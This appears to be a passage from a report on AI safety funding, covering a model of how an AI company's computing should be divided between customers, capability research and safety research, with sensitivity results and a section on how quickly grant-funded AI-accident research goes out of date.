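| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | With early, customer-funded safety research | Reduction in percentage points | Threshold for customers to pay |
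|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 | 63.5% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 | 63.5% |
| 25% | 13.8% | 11.2 | 63.5% |
| 75% | 51.0% | 24.0 | 63.5% |
| 90% | 69.4% | 20.6 | 63.5% |

Changing the starting probability doesn't change the threshold, because it multiplies all the hazards by the same factor and the comparison depends only on their ratio. People who disagree completely about how dangerous AI is could therefore agree on who should pay, just as people who disagree about the risk of laboratory accidents can agree that one virus is 20 times as risky as another.

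The value of the research, however, depends on the starting probability. The plan removes ten times as much risk if that probability is 75% as it does if it is 5%. A funder comparing AI safety with work on pandemics or asteroids needs to know how much risk the plan would remove, so they can't use the model to avoid the debate over Carlsmith's estimate.

The size of the benefit also depends on a judgement about how well safety research works. Gan adopted the AI Futures Project's view that a slower, more careful approach would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. Under that assumption, the early customer-funded plan leaves a risk of 51%. The plan leaves 58% if the pause would cut the risk only to 50%, and 43% if the pause would cut it to 30%. The threshold varies only between 62% and 64.5%.

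Other changes do reverse the answer. If capability research already takes more than 64% of the computing power, cutting it causes little delay, so the cut should come from there regardless of how much customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 62% of its spending on computing went to something other than paying customers in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. These figures are a loose measure of research's share because they also include free users and internal use. Taken at face value, they shift the recommended cut from customers to capability research in about a year.

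How the model values customers' services matters even more. In the model, each extra unit of computing power is worth less to customers than the one before. If that value falls faster than in the baseline, the threshold can exceed 100%, which means capability research should always be worthwhile. If it falls more slowly, the threshold drops to 43% or less. Gan describes this as a choice about how to value services, not an estimate.

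Gan tried 13 assumptions about how safety research works and looked for a fixed division of computing power that would do tolerably well under all of them. Not knowing how productive safety research is added at most 0.28 percentage points of risk, as long as safety work did not also speed up capabilities. When it did, the added risk was about 5 to 8 points. Within this model, finding out whether safety research also advances capabilities would be worth much more than finding out exactly how productive it is.

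The chosen division isn't necessarily safe. The baseline assumes that the danger ends when the company finishes, perhaps because the final system can help control its successors. When Gan dropped that assumption, the fixed plan left a 99% chance of catastrophe in the main case.

### Research that dates within a grant

Reviewers of proposals on AI accidents also have to judge whether the results will still matter when they arrive. A full round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months. If the project then takes a year, its results come 18 to 20 months after the application. In Gan's reference case, the whole period of rapid progress lasts only 18 months. A careful and feasible study of how often a particular model misbehaves may therefore be published when nobody uses that model any more.

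A technique that worked on earlier AI systems may fail on a more capable one. This gives reviewers a reason to prefer methods that other people can rerun cheaply on the next model. It also weakens the evidence reviewers usually rely on, because an applicant's record shows what they achieved with earlier systems. A panel that relies on that record could fund a method that will soon stop working.

The people best placed to keep up tend to work for the developers or depend on them. Only the companies know how many tasks their agents perform, which failures they left unpublished, and how they divide their computing power, and even they may not know very precisely. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, but based this on rough labels for a single week. Gan's model draws on Anthropic's published accounts, and Gan used the company's AI, Claude, to check the algebra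 and write the simulations.

These ties could bias an estimate in either direction. Employees may play down a danger that could lead to regulation, or play it up because they joined the company to work on it. Funders have a similar problem. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith and commissioned the reviews of his report, and Carlsmith wrote that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it. The superforecasters were further removed from the field and gave lower estimates, but they had less direct knowledge of the technology. A funder who excludes everyone with a stake in AI will lose many of the reviewers who could tell that a proposed experiment is out of date.
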